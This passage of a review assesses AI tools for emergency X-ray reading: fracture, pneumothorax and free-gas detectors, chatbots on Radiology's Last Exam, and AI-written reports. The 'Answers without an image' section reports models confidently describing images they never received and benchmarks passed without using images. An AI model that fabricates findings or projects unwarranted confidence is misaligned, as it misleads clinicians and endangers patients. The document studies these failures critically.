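A doctor deciding whether to put in a chest drain has to know how much air has escaped from the lung and how well the patient is coping. On an upright X-ray, the air rises to the top of the chest and the edge of the lung is visible. But the sickest patients at night are usually X-rayed lying flat, so the air spreads across the front and towards the base of the lung, where the edge may not show.

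Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a Fujifilm product on such films from the emergency department and intensive care unit of the University of Tokyo Hospital. They compared its results with CT scans taken within six hours and counted each side of the chest separately. The software found 61% of pneumothoraces, with a specificity of 94%.

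The software's sensitivity depended heavily on the size of the pneumothorax. It missed only one of about 39 that were deeper than 35 mm on CT, a sensitivity of 97.4% (95% confidence interval 83.6% to 99.6%). For smaller ones, sensitivity was only 45%. The 35 mm threshold comes from research on injured patients, in whom doctors consider it safe to observe a smaller pneumothorax without a drain. If that rule is sound, the software detects nearly all of those most likely to need a drain. Intensive care specialists reading without AI also had difficulty with small pneumothoraces, finding 94% of the large ones but only 66% overall.

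The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about new emergencies than it seems. In 50 of the 114 pneumothoraces, the patient already had a chest drain, so doctors knew about the problem and were presumably checking on it. The researchers also had to exclude 22 cases in which the patient received a drain between the X-ray and the CT scan, because the drain would have changed the size of the pneumothorax. Those cases were probably among the most urgent.

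False alarms matter too, because a drain can injure a healthy lung. The software raised 19 false alarms among 340 sides of the chest without a pneumothorax. Skin folds caused ten of them, because a fold can produce a line that looks like the edge of a lung. Large air spaces in lungs damaged by emphysema caused another four, and a drain pushed into one of these spaces can itself cause a pneumothorax. The software also colours the suspicious area without specifying whether it has detected a pneumothorax, a nodule or a patch of infected lung, which makes its results harder to interpret. It was much less likely to detect a pneumothorax when the patient was rotated, which is hard to avoid when X-raying someone who cannot move.

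Results on ordinary emergency patients rest on very few cases. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, from the same Madrid hospital as the bone study, reports a sensitivity of 100% for pneumothorax, but only three of the 784 patients had one. The software marked one of the three as doubtful, and the calculation excluded that case. The confidence interval, 15.8% to 100%, matches two detections out of two. Even with the four cases from Alicante, of which ChestView found three, there are only seven pneumothoraces across two products, far too few to establish that misses are rare.

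Much larger tests have used selected cases. The Australian company Annalise-AI sells software that checks chest X-rays for several urgent findings. According to Innolitics' *Annalise Enterprise*, a summary of the product's regulatory file, the company's evidence included 3,252 cases from four American hospital sites. The area under the curve was 0.984 for pneumothorax and 0.989 for tension pneumothorax. In a separate timing test, the software took 42 seconds on average to return a result. Doctors should treat a tension pneumothorax before taking an X-ray, so even that may be too slow, but a flag could still help a patient whose doctor had not recognised the condition.

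### Free gas in the abdomen

The X-ray itself limits the software more for a suspected perforation than for a hip or chest problem. The *Reappraisal* study of 250 patients in Taiwan found free gas on 98% of films taken with the patient lying on their left side, 85% of erect chest films, and 78.7% of chest films taken with the patient flat on their back.

That last figure is higher than most doctors would expect, and it probably overstates what they would find at night. When the patient is lying flat, there is usually no crescent of air under the diaphragm, so the researchers had to search for a long list of subtler signs. The most common, an oval dark patch over the liver, appeared on only 34% of the flat chest films. Every patient in the series had a perforation, so the study could not measure how often a reader would see the same signs in a healthy abdomen and wrongly diagnose one. More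 than nine in ten of the perforations were in the upper digestive tract, so the percentages may not hold for a perforated colon.

The first deep-learning models for detecting pneumoperitoneum date from 2020 and 2021. In *Sensitivity and Specificity Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Detection of Pneumoperitoneum* (2020), Goyal, Austin-Strohbehn and colleagues collected 1,287 chest X-rays from 13 American hospitals. They trained their models only on images from the fixed machines at one academic hospital, then tested them on 402 images from portable machines and other hospitals. Their best model had a sensitivity of 91.6% and a specificity of 89.9%, and it did about as well on portable X-rays as on the rest, even though its training data included none.

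Su and colleagues reported a lower sensitivity of 87.5% the following year, but the two studies measured different things. Goyal's radiologists labelled the X-rays from the images alone, so a perforation with no visible gas could not count as a miss. Su's team used operation records as well as radiology reports. Their network missed perforations in patients with no gas under the diaphragm, partly because most of the positive images in its training set showed the typical crescent. A network trained that way would probably also perform poorly on X-rays of patients lying flat.

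Goyal's false alarms came most often from gas inside the stomach or small bowel, which normally lies below the left side of the diaphragm. Doctors also make this mistake. The right side is easier to judge because the liver fills the space and any gas above it stands out.

Products have since reached the market. The American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cleared a version of the Annalise software for free gas and fluid around the lung in March 2023 (Innolitics, *Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Trauma*, 2023). In April 2025 it cleared Annalise Enterprise, which covers more findings, as triage and notification software (FDA, 2025). In the test on 3,252 cases, the area under the curve for free gas was 0.987, compared with 0.957 for Goyal's best model and 0.889 for Su's. In a sales document, the competitor Lunit (2025) also lists free gas among the findings that its chest software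 detects.

FDA clearance is a weaker endorsement than a surgeon may assume. For triage software of this class, the FDA requires an area under the curve above 0.95 and a sensitivity and specificity above 80%, according to Innolitics. A product could therefore miss nearly one in five cases of visible gas and still qualify. That is defensible for software that only moves an X-ray up a radiologist's queue, since the radiologist reads the others later, but it is a poor basis for reassurance at night, when no radiologist is there to read them. The manufacturer of the 2023 product does not intend it to rule out a finding or to be the sole basis for clinical decisions. Most cases in that product's test had gas on the right or on both sides, and Innolitics repeats a warning that performance may differ when the gas is only on the left.

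The test of Annalise Enterprise compared the software's readings with those agreed by at least two radiologists. If the radiologists judged the X-rays alone, the score of 0.987 measures only how well the software detects gas that radiologists can see on an X-ray. To settle how accurate the software would be in a night service, a study would need to run it on the X-rays of consecutive emergency patients with abdominal pain and check every patient by CT, operation or follow-up. No one appears to have published such a study.

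CT shows free gas much better than X-rays do, but software that reads CT scans still misses small amounts. Brejnebøl, Nielsen and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence based detection of pneumoperitoneum on CT scans*, tested an algorithm on 331 consecutive Danish patients with acute abdominal pain and found a sensitivity of only 52% at a specificity of 99%. *PACT-3D, a deep learning algorithm for pneumoperitoneum detection in abdominal CT scans* reports a better result for a later model, with a sensitivity of 81–83% in tests that included 6,351 scans collected prospectively in Taiwan. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of an artificial intelligence algorithm for detecting pneumoperitoneum*, report 84.3% on emergency scans from a Beijing hospital. In all three studies, sensitivity rose sharply, to between 81% and 98%, when the researchers left out scans with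 the smallest volumes of gas. But a small or partly sealed hole may release only a few bubbles, and the surgeon needs to know about them. A hospital that sends every suspected perforation for CT therefore still needs a person to read the scan.

### Bowel obstruction

The bone and chest tools in these studies do not check for bowel obstruction, which requires an abdominal X-ray. If a hospital is offered software that does, it should ask for results measured against CT in patients who arrived with pain, vomiting or a swollen abdomen. The comparison with CT matters because the X-ray itself can be misleading, as it was for two of Rao and Williams's patients in Brisbane.

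A correct flag would also leave most of the surgeon's questions unanswered. Swollen loops of bowel on the film suggest a blockage, but the surgeon has to know its cause and whether the bowel still has a blood supply. An obstruction caused by scar tissue often clears without surgery, while a strangulated loop can die within hours. The two can look alike on a plain film, so doctors rely on CT and repeated examination to tell them apart. Software that reads the plain film could at best prompt an earlier CT scan.

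### Why a correct flag does not settle the operation

Software may correctly flag free gas in two patients who need different treatment. One has a rigid abdomen and falling blood pressure, and needs an urgent operation. The other feels well, had keyhole surgery the day before, during which the surgeon inflated the abdomen with gas, and probably needs nothing. Harmless gas of this kind is common in hospitals. Of the 634 X-rays with free gas in Goyal and colleagues' collection, 182 came from patients who had recently had an operation. A model that receives only the image cannot reliably distinguish the two causes, however well it detects gas.

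When a bone is broken, the image gives the surgeon more of the information she needs, because it shows how far the pieces have moved. Even so, doctors often disagree about how to grade the fracture. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Development and validation of a deep learning-based automatic detection and classification model* that doctors often misclassify Garden I and II fractures. They have built a model to grade femoral neck fractures automatically from X-rays and CT. Reliable grading would bring software closer to informing the choice between screws and a new joint, but the surgeon would still have to consider how well the patient walked before the fall and whether the joint was already arthritic. With a broken limb, she must also check whether the skin is intact and whether blood is reaching the foot or hand.

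How urgently a patient needs treatment depends as much on their condition as on what the X-ray shows. A small pneumothorax in someone who is breathing comfortably may need only observation. The same pneumothorax is more dangerous in a patient on a ventilator, because the machine pushes air into the lungs under pressure and can force more out through the leak. Shock makes each hour of delay more dangerous for a patient with a perforated ulcer, and doctors detect shock from the pulse, blood pressure and blood tests.

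Machine learning has not yet done much to improve predictions of whether a patient will survive the operation, even when it works from medical records instead of images. Lex and colleagues also reviewed 21 studies that predicted outcomes after hip fracture surgery. For predicting death, the average area under the curve was 0.84 for machine learning and 0.79 for conventional statistics, a difference that could be due to chance. Better predictions would help, but they would not settle whether to operate. A frail woman with a broken hip may reasonably choose a risky operation to relieve her pain, and another patient with the same risk may refuse.

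Detection still matters despite these limits. A doctor who has overlooked gas under the diaphragm cannot consider it alongside the patient's blood pressure, and a flag that prompts a second look could save the patient's life. A flag may also be reason enough to order a scan or arrange a transfer.

Hospitals should therefore be careful about sending flagged X-rays straight to a surgeon's phone. The surgeon would see the image and the AI's mark, but would not know how the abdomen felt on examination, which blood thinners the patient takes or whether the patient had an operation the day before. The emergency doctor still has to call the surgeon with this information.

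## General-purpose AI models and AI-written reports

Unlike detection tools, which cover a fixed list of findings, general-purpose chatbots will answer questions about almost any image. An emergency doctor working at night can photograph the X-ray on her screen, send it to a product such as ChatGPT and ask what it shows. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, surveyed ten radiologists and trainees and found that many already used such chatbots to discuss cases and get a first interpretation of difficult images. Some developers are also building models that write whole X-ray reports for hospitals.

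### How a model writes about an image

A classifier with ten findings on its list outputs ten scores for every X-ray. A vision-language model outputs sentences. One part of it, the image encoder, turns patches of the image into lists of numbers. A language model takes those numbers together with the user's question and generates an answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, given the image, the question and the words so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

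P(answer) = P(word 1 | image, question) × P(word 2 | image, question, word 1) × …

Training teaches a model to predict the text that people wrote about each image. Most chest X-rays show no pneumothorax, so a model can learn to write "no pneumothorax" while making little use of the image.

Errors in AI-written reports are harder to limit than a classifier's errors. A pneumothorax classifier can only miss a pneumothorax or raise a false alarm. A hospital can count both errors and lower the threshold if there are too many misses. A written report can leave out a fracture, add one that does not exist, place one in the wrong arm or refer to an earlier X-ray that nobody took, and no single threshold controls all of these errors. If the report does not mention a pneumothorax, the doctor cannot tell whether that means a negative result.

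The rule of three still applies, but only to one kind of error at a time. If a model finds all 300 pneumothoraces in a test, that result doesn't show how often it misses perforations or reports fractures that aren't there. Testers also have to start the count again whenever a developer replaces the model behind a chatbot.

However, free-text reports can describe abnormalities outside a preset list of findings. The Dutch clearing software probably missed a mass at the root of the lung because its list did not include that finding.

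### Radiology's Last Exam

Datta's team, at the CRASH Lab of Ashoka University in India, tested chatbots on cases intended to be hard even for radiologists. Two radiologists chose 50 images (24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays) from those that colleagues at several institutions had sent in. Each image had one definite diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Four radiologists, four trainees and five chatbots each gave the most specific diagnosis they could, and a partly correct answer earned half a mark.

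In September 2025 the radiologists averaged 83%. The best chatbot, GPT-5, scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. On the 13 X-rays, the radiologists scored 89% and GPT-5 scored 31%. Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer made little difference.

Two months later, the team reported a large improvement in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the same cases through Google's website, and an average of 57% over three runs through the programming interface. The lab keeps the images private, so the model is unlikely to have learned the answers in training. Gemini 3 Pro correctly diagnosed a case of acute appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for an intussusception, in which one length of bowel slides inside another.

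The claim that Gemini overtook the trainees is less well supported. It relies on the trainees' overall score of 45%, but the original paper also reports that they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. An overall score cannot be lower than all three. Their average, weighted by the number of cases, is 56%, which would put Gemini 3 Pro roughly level with the trainees.

In 2026 the lab tested 16 models on 200 cases and began to score confidence as well, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A model rates its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A high-confidence diagnosis earns full points if it is correct and loses as many if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A reader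 who was fully confident on every case would have to be right about 75% of the time to match the radiologists' score and about 69% of the time to match the model's.

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly equalled the radiologists. It ranked lower on the main measure, which must be largely because it was too confident in wrong answers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at passing uncertain cases to a human. Models that anyone can download, and those trained specifically for medicine, attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The lab thinks several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. It plans to keep adding models but does not seem to have published results for any released since.

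Scoring abstention makes a test more useful for judging night use, because "I don't know" would at least prompt the doctor to order a scan or call someone. The instructions in the 2025 test forbade the chatbots from expressing uncertainty, so the results cannot show whether they would otherwise have hedged.

The new scoring is still lenient by clinical standards. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, a model maximises its score by answering whenever its confidence is above 50%. Su and colleagues kept the same cut-off for their free-gas software, which is far too low for deciding to send home a patient with a possible perforation.

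Clinicians are overconfident too. גואטה (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה*, describes an Israeli study in which professionals were right about only 37% of difficult X-rays but were still very confident. If a doctor and a chatbot disagree about a difficult X-ray, the doctor cannot safely choose between the two readings by how confident each one sounds.

### From puzzle cases to a collapsed lung

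Radiology's Last Exam, a 2025 test, is much more like a specialist examination than a night shift. It deliberately uses hard cases, and every case has a diagnosis to find, so it doesn't measure how often a model raises false alarms. Most emergency X-rays show a common injury or nothing wrong. The doctor has examined the patient and usually asks a narrower question, such as whether the wrist is broken. GPT-5 could therefore score 30% on the exam and still recognise most broken wrists. A model that names rare diseases well might also raise too many false alarms on normal X-rays.

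Tests on pneumothorax come closer to ordinary emergency work, and the results are poor. *Comparison of emergency physicians and artificial intelligence models in pneumothorax detection* (Cakiroglu, Arac and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and thirteen emergency doctors on the same chest X-rays, from 265 patients with a pneumothorax and 267 without. The models had to answer yes or no. Sensitivity was 44.5% for ChatGPT, 52.5% for Gemini and 64.5% for the doctors.

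The table applies these results to the tall young man with sudden chest pain, whose chance of a pneumothorax before the X-ray was 20%. The last row uses the average for specialised detection software from a review of 23 studies that *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* cites. Those studies used different X-rays, so the last row is only roughly comparable with the rows above.

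| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | His chance after a negative answer | His chance after a positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44.5% | 95.5% | 13% | 71% |
| Gemini | 52.5% | 79.0% | 13% | 38% |
| Emergency doctors | 64.5% | 99.6% | 8% | 98% |
| Specialised software, pooled | 87% | 95% | 3% | 81% |

A negative answer from either chatbot hardly changes the doctor's estimate of the chance of a pneumothorax. Cakiroglu and colleagues had excluded patients whose pneumothorax was visible only on CT, so the films were not unusually hard. Their abstract gives no version numbers for ChatGPT or Gemini, which is a serious gap because the best score on Radiology's Last Exam rose by more than 20 points in about three months.

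*New frontiers in radiologic interpretation* does name the model versions it tested, though all are now old. In patients over 12, ChatGPT-4o identified the pneumothorax in all three attempts in 69.6% of cases, Claude 3.5 in 64.9% and Gemini 2.0 in 57.4%. ChatGPT-4o identified 81.6% of large pneumothoraces but only 42.2% of small ones. In the 24 younger children, no model exceeded 21%. Every patient in the study had a pneumothorax, so a program that diagnosed one in everybody would have scored 100%.

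*Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* tested two models on 2,000 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax. One model caught 88% of the cases, which is close to the specialised software. Only 55% of its positive answers were right, which means it also diagnosed a pneumothorax in about 72% of the patients without one. If 5% of patients had a pneumothorax, about one in 16 of its positive answers would be right. The other model caught 57% of the cases and gave false alarms in about 29% of the patients without a pneumothorax.

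Güzel, Özenbaş and Koç (2026) reported a larger evaluation in *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* and concluded that doctors should not use such models to exclude a pneumothorax. They see more promise in using them to confirm positive findings. ChatGPT's high specificity in Cakiroglu's test gives that idea some support, but Gemini's specificity does not.

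### Answers without an image

A model can also score well on a test of image reading without reading the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University first wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to leading models with no image attached. A typical question asked what type of fracture was visible "in this chest X-ray". The models should have pointed out that the image was missing, but on average they confidently described details of the non-existent image more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add, most models did so 90–100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage.

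The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose images that did not exist, repeating the request 200 times for each of several image types, including chest X-rays. The model reported disease more often than normal results. Hospital images do sometimes get lost between systems. If an X-ray fails to upload at night, the doctor could receive a detailed report on an image the model never received, with no error message.

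The researchers then measured how much a model's test score depends on the image. They ran four models on six published benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average, with the medical benchmarks at the high end. The researchers also took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark with about 696,000 questions. On held-out questions it beat every leading model and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

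The model presumably learned patterns in how the question-writers worded the questions and the wrong options. A developer who advertises that its product scored higher than radiologists on such a benchmark has therefore not shown that the product can read an X-ray.

The figure of 70–80% makes the problem look somewhat larger than it is, because models can get some answers right by guessing. On VQA-RAD, a medical benchmark of yes-or-no questions, a model with 70% accuracy would keep 71% of its score if it guessed at random. Guessing also affects the researchers' remedy, which is to delete every question that any of the models answered correctly without the image. This removed 74% and 77% of the questions from two medical and scientific benchmarks with five options per question, but three models guessing at random would have removed about 49%. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on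 the questions that remained in the general medical benchmark.

GPT-5.1 did worse, however, when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so the original wording must have let it rely on more than luck. Asadi and colleagues claim only that the usual tests cannot distinguish models that use images from models that do not, and they do not claim that models never use them.

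A better test is to change the image and keep the question the same. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. A model that had relied on the image should usually change its answer. Three of the five vision-language models changed only about half of the answers they had originally got right. A fourth changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same, and LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question.

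A language model that received no X-rays scored 55.3% over all the questions, higher than two of the models that did. It scored 91.8% on a group of questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered yes. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. The models' expressed confidence was also no higher when a correct answer depended on the part of the image that radiologists had marked as abnormal.

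Anyone can download all of these models, and several are small, so the leading commercial models may do better. Not every model failed when given the wrong image. Gemma-4-26B usually declined to answer when shown a photograph of a cat, because it did not detect a chest.

A coloured heat map over the X-ray may not give a doctor good reason to trust the model's reading. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian news article, describes an Indian audit that compared the areas four models weighted most heavily with the areas radiologists had marked. In typical cases, the models located the abnormality no better than a template of where such abnormalities usually occur. When the abnormality was in an unusual place, two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, did locate it from the image itself.

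General-purpose models seem weaker in perception than in medical knowledge. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study of chest images in which accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts gave the model a written description of the findings. That is little help to an emergency doctor alone at night, because describing the findings correctly is the hard part. The same study found that better-written explanations made readers more likely to accept the model's suggestions, whether right or wrong.

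### Reports that radiologists would accept

Report-writing models have a narrower task than chatbots, and the best of them perform much better. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes how Hwang and colleagues in Seoul tested KARA-CXR, a model from the Korean company Soombit.ai that was trained on 8.8 million chest X-ray reports. Seven chest radiologists judged its reports and those of human radiologists in three clinical settings. They considered 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of the human reports acceptable as written or with minor changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

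Under a stricter criterion that allowed no changes, 66.8% of the AI's reports were acceptable, compared with 75.7% of the radiologists'. The stricter criterion is the relevant one at night without a radiologist, because nobody is there to make minor changes and the emergency doctor may not know that the report needs any.

The AI and the radiologists also made different errors. The AI identified 81.2% of the X-rays with abnormalities that needed attention, and the radiologists identified 59.4%. But the AI correctly reported no such abnormality in only 81% of the other X-rays, compared with 93.6% for the radiologists. If 100 of 1,000 patients had such an abnormality, the AI would find 81 of them and raise 171 false alarms, while the radiologists would find 59 and raise 58 false alarms. The acceptability score does not show this trade-off. Most of the radiologists in the study said the AI reports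 were not yet reliable enough to replace their own.

A comparison in an emergency department was more favourable to AI, at least for one product. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covered 478 patients who came to a Seoul hospital with a fever or breathing symptoms and had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Five models wrote reports from the X-rays, and three chest radiologists rated these and the original human reports without knowing their source.

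| Source of report | Acceptable with at most minor changes | Unacceptable miss that mattered clinically | Contained information no single X-ray could provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 84.5% | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| Radiologists | 74.3% | 13.9% | 0.1% |
| MedGemma | 71.4% | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 65.6% | 24.5% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 63.7% | 25.9% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 41.1% | 43.0% | 11.0% |

AIRead did better than the radiologists even under the stricter criterion, by 58.2% to 43.5%. It is a Soombit.ai product, and both senior authors list the company as an affiliation. The human reports may have been easy to beat. Trainees wrote most of those from before March 2024, and a national trainee strike then left overstretched senior radiologists to cover the emergency department. The radiologists' median report was five words long and MedGemma's was 275, so the raters could probably guess the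 source of many reports.

The last column of the table shows what Lim and colleagues call hallucination. They count references to things such as an earlier X-ray or the patient's history, but not reports of abnormalities that aren't there. AIRead's rate of 0.3% therefore excludes false findings. Its reports described a cloudy area in the lungs of 65 of the 221 patients who had none on CT.

Clear writing was also a poor guide to accuracy. The raters judged the language of Lingshu's reports clear 88% of the time, more often than the radiologists'. But Lingshu had the most serious misses, including all nine pneumothoraces.

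None of the five models reported the only case of free gas in the abdomen. A single case is weak evidence, and the gas may not have been visible on the X-ray. The models also found none of the ten cases of miliary nodules, tiny spots throughout the lungs that can indicate tuberculosis.

Other results lie between these two. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI-written chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. Readers judged that findings were missing from 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists'.

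Developers are also trying to supply the context that a single image lacks, which could prevent some errors. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that drafts reports from the image together with the patient's earlier images and clinical details. The developer states that it was the only system it tested to reach the pass mark in a simulation of the FRCR, the British specialist examination for radiologists. An independent group should repeat the test and, given the mirage study's findings, include a run without the images.

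### Drafting reports in a working hospital

Almost all of this evidence comes from stored images, but *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* tested a model called Janus-Pro-CXR prospectively. Two junior radiologists independently reported each patient's X-ray, one by editing the AI draft as needed and the other by writing a report from scratch. A senior radiologist then reviewed and corrected the reports before the hospital used them.

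The reports that began as AI drafts had a mean quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for the others. The difference of about 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.28) is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI-assisted reports also scored higher for agreement with the expert reading, at 4.30 compared with 4.14. Their scores varied less, which suggests that the drafts may have helped most by preventing the weakest reports.

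This is good evidence that AI drafts can help junior radiologists who have a senior colleague to check their work. In a night service without a radiologist, the draft would go to an emergency doctor, who has less training in finding its mistakes and may have to act on it before anyone else sees the X-ray.

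## What experiments show when clinicians read with AI

A flag or a draft report helps a patient only if it improves the treating clinician's decisions. Researchers study this in multi-reader experiments, in which the same people read the same X-rays with and without the software.

### How a multi-reader experiment works

FRACT-AI, an Oxford-led study of fracture reading, is a useful example because 12 of its 18 readers were emergency doctors, orthopaedic surgeons, nurse practitioners or physiotherapists, and only six were radiologists or reporting radiographers. Novak, Hollowday and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*. Each profession supplied one junior, one mid-career and one senior reader. They read 500 X-rays unaided, then read them again with marks from BoneView, the product that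 Salzmann's team tested on hips. A month's washout between the two readings gave them time to forget individual cases. Two senior bone radiologists decided which X-rays showed a fracture, and a third settled disagreements.

Because each reader serves as their own control, a small group can be enough to detect a modest change. Half of the films showed a fracture. Researchers raise the share of fractures in this way so that readers see enough of them, including rare ones, in a few hundred films.

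Enrichment also makes the software look more trustworthy to its users. In FRACT-AI, about 89% of BoneView's fracture flags were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 65% would be correct in the Alicante emergency department, where 18% of bone X-rays showed a fracture. A doctor who finds that a third of the flags are false may start to ignore the correct ones too.

The choice of X-rays may also exaggerate the benefit. Novak and colleagues left out obvious fractures, such as those displaced by more than 5 mm, where software helps least. Participants always read without AI first, so some of the improvement with AI could come from practice. They also had no patient to examine, no queue and nothing at stake. They probably read worse than they would in the hospital because they couldn't examine the patient, but better because nobody interrupted them.

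### Who gains, and by how much

The trial registry ISRCTN posted the FRACT-AI results under the same title in January 2026, without peer review. The table gives the figures for any abnormality, which in this set was nearly always a fracture.

| Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctors | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
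| Orthopaedic surgeons | 82.3% | 86.2% | 74.4% | 88.2% |
| Emergency nurse practitioners | 83.3% | 87.8% | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| Radiologists | 85.3% | 88.9% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| Reporting radiographers | 88.2% | 89.2% | 89.7% | 91.2% |
| All 18 readers | 82.8% | 86.7% | 82.9% | 90.4% |

Each profession had only three readers, so the differences between professions could easily be due to chance. The table leaves out the physiotherapists because their figures are identical to the nurses', presumably through a copying error, and the nurses' row may be the wrong one. (The file also contains a confidence interval that excludes its own estimate.)

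The pooled result is more certain. For fractures alone, sensitivity rose from 81.5% to 85.5% with the software, and specificity rose from 84.2% to 90.9%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 had a fracture, these readers would find eight more fractures with the software and raise 54 fewer false alarms. The larger benefit in this study was sparing people without fractures a cast or a scan, although most discussion of AI at night is about missed injuries. The readers took about 43 seconds a case with or without the software.

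Junior staff's sensitivity improved most with AI, from 81.2% to 87.8%. The most senior readers improved from 78.2% to 81.9%. They found fewer abnormalities than the juniors both with and without AI, but they also raised fewer false alarms.

Other experiments have found larger gains in sensitivity. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, pooled 17 studies in which clinicians looked for fractures on X-rays, CT or MRI. Sensitivity rose from 73% to 87% and specificity hardly changed. On X-rays alone the gain was 12 percentage points, three times that in FRACT-AI. Junior clinicians gained 21 points (interval 14 to 28) and senior ones 10 (−2 to 23). Zhang and colleagues call that difference significant, but the intervals look too wide to support the claim.

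Many of these studies used enriched case sets. In 11 of the 18 X-ray studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, the reference standard was also weak because it was based on experts' readings of X-rays.

Results for chest X-rays are similar. In Anderson and colleagues' test of 24 doctors, sensitivity rose from 76% to 86% with the software, and specificity from 84% to 87%. Emergency, family and internal medicine doctors missed 44.5% fewer abnormalities, and radiologists missed 30% fewer. The two groups no longer differed significantly when using the software, but the test had too few readers to show that it eliminated the gap, as the developers say it did. Panels of 17 radiologists labelled both the training images and the test images. If they were the same people, the software had been trained to agree with the radiologists whose labels were used to score the test.

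Experienced emergency doctors can also benefit. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases. A gain that large suggests they missed many of these cases without AI, as the emergency doctors in Cakiroglu's test did.

### The state of the evidence

In a November 2026 review of 21 studies, Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI improves people's reading of X-rays, but they rated only the evidence for the direction of the effect, not its size. Eighteen of the studies were retrospective, and none measured patient outcomes such as harm from a missed diagnosis or time to treatment. Only ten compared readers with and without AI, and the one randomised trial among them was about breast screening.

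One of the better studies in the review followed 969 injured patients in France. Radiologists using AI were right in 97.6% of cases, emergency doctors without it in 93%, and two AI products alone in 92% to 93%. The study did not include emergency doctors using AI, the group that matters most for a night service.

The review's search was narrow. The team used four databases, accepted only English and Spanish papers, restricted the PubMed search to clinical trials and screened only the first 200 results from Google Scholar. They could not obtain 23 of the 96 reports they sought. Zhang and colleagues found 28 studies of clinicians looking for fractures with and without AI. Of these, 27 fall within the review's date range, but none is among the 21 studies it included. The review therefore covers only part of the field, but its finding about patient outcomes probably still holds for multi-reader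 experiments, because re-reading stored images cannot affect what happened to the patients.

### Readers who gained nothing, and software that did better alone

EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 study from Munich in which five radiologists, with one to six years of experience, read X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. They read every case five times, once unaided and once with each of four commercial products. None of the products improved overall accuracy. For nodules and for fluid around the lung, some radiologists were less accurate with certain products because of extra false alarms.

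Four of the five radiologists still felt more confident with AI, and some pairings led to fewer requests for a senior opinion. If AI made a trainee working alone at night more confident but no more accurate, and the trainee therefore rang the consultant less often, the service would be less safe.

This study used consecutive patients, which makes it more realistic than one with an enriched set. But its reference standard was the final clinical report, with CT where available. A nodule that the software found but the report missed would count as a false alarm, so the figures may slightly understate the products' accuracy.

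In other experiments, the software alone found more abnormal cases than clinicians did when using it. In FRACT-AI, BoneView alone found 87.5% of the abnormal cases, compared with 81.5% for emergency doctors using it. A doctor who accepted every flag would have found at least 87.5%, so these doctors must have rejected at least 7% of the correct flags. They also rejected false flags, and their specificity was 91.9%, compared with 87.7% for the software alone. OccuNet alone also found slightly more hip fractures than emergency doctors using it.

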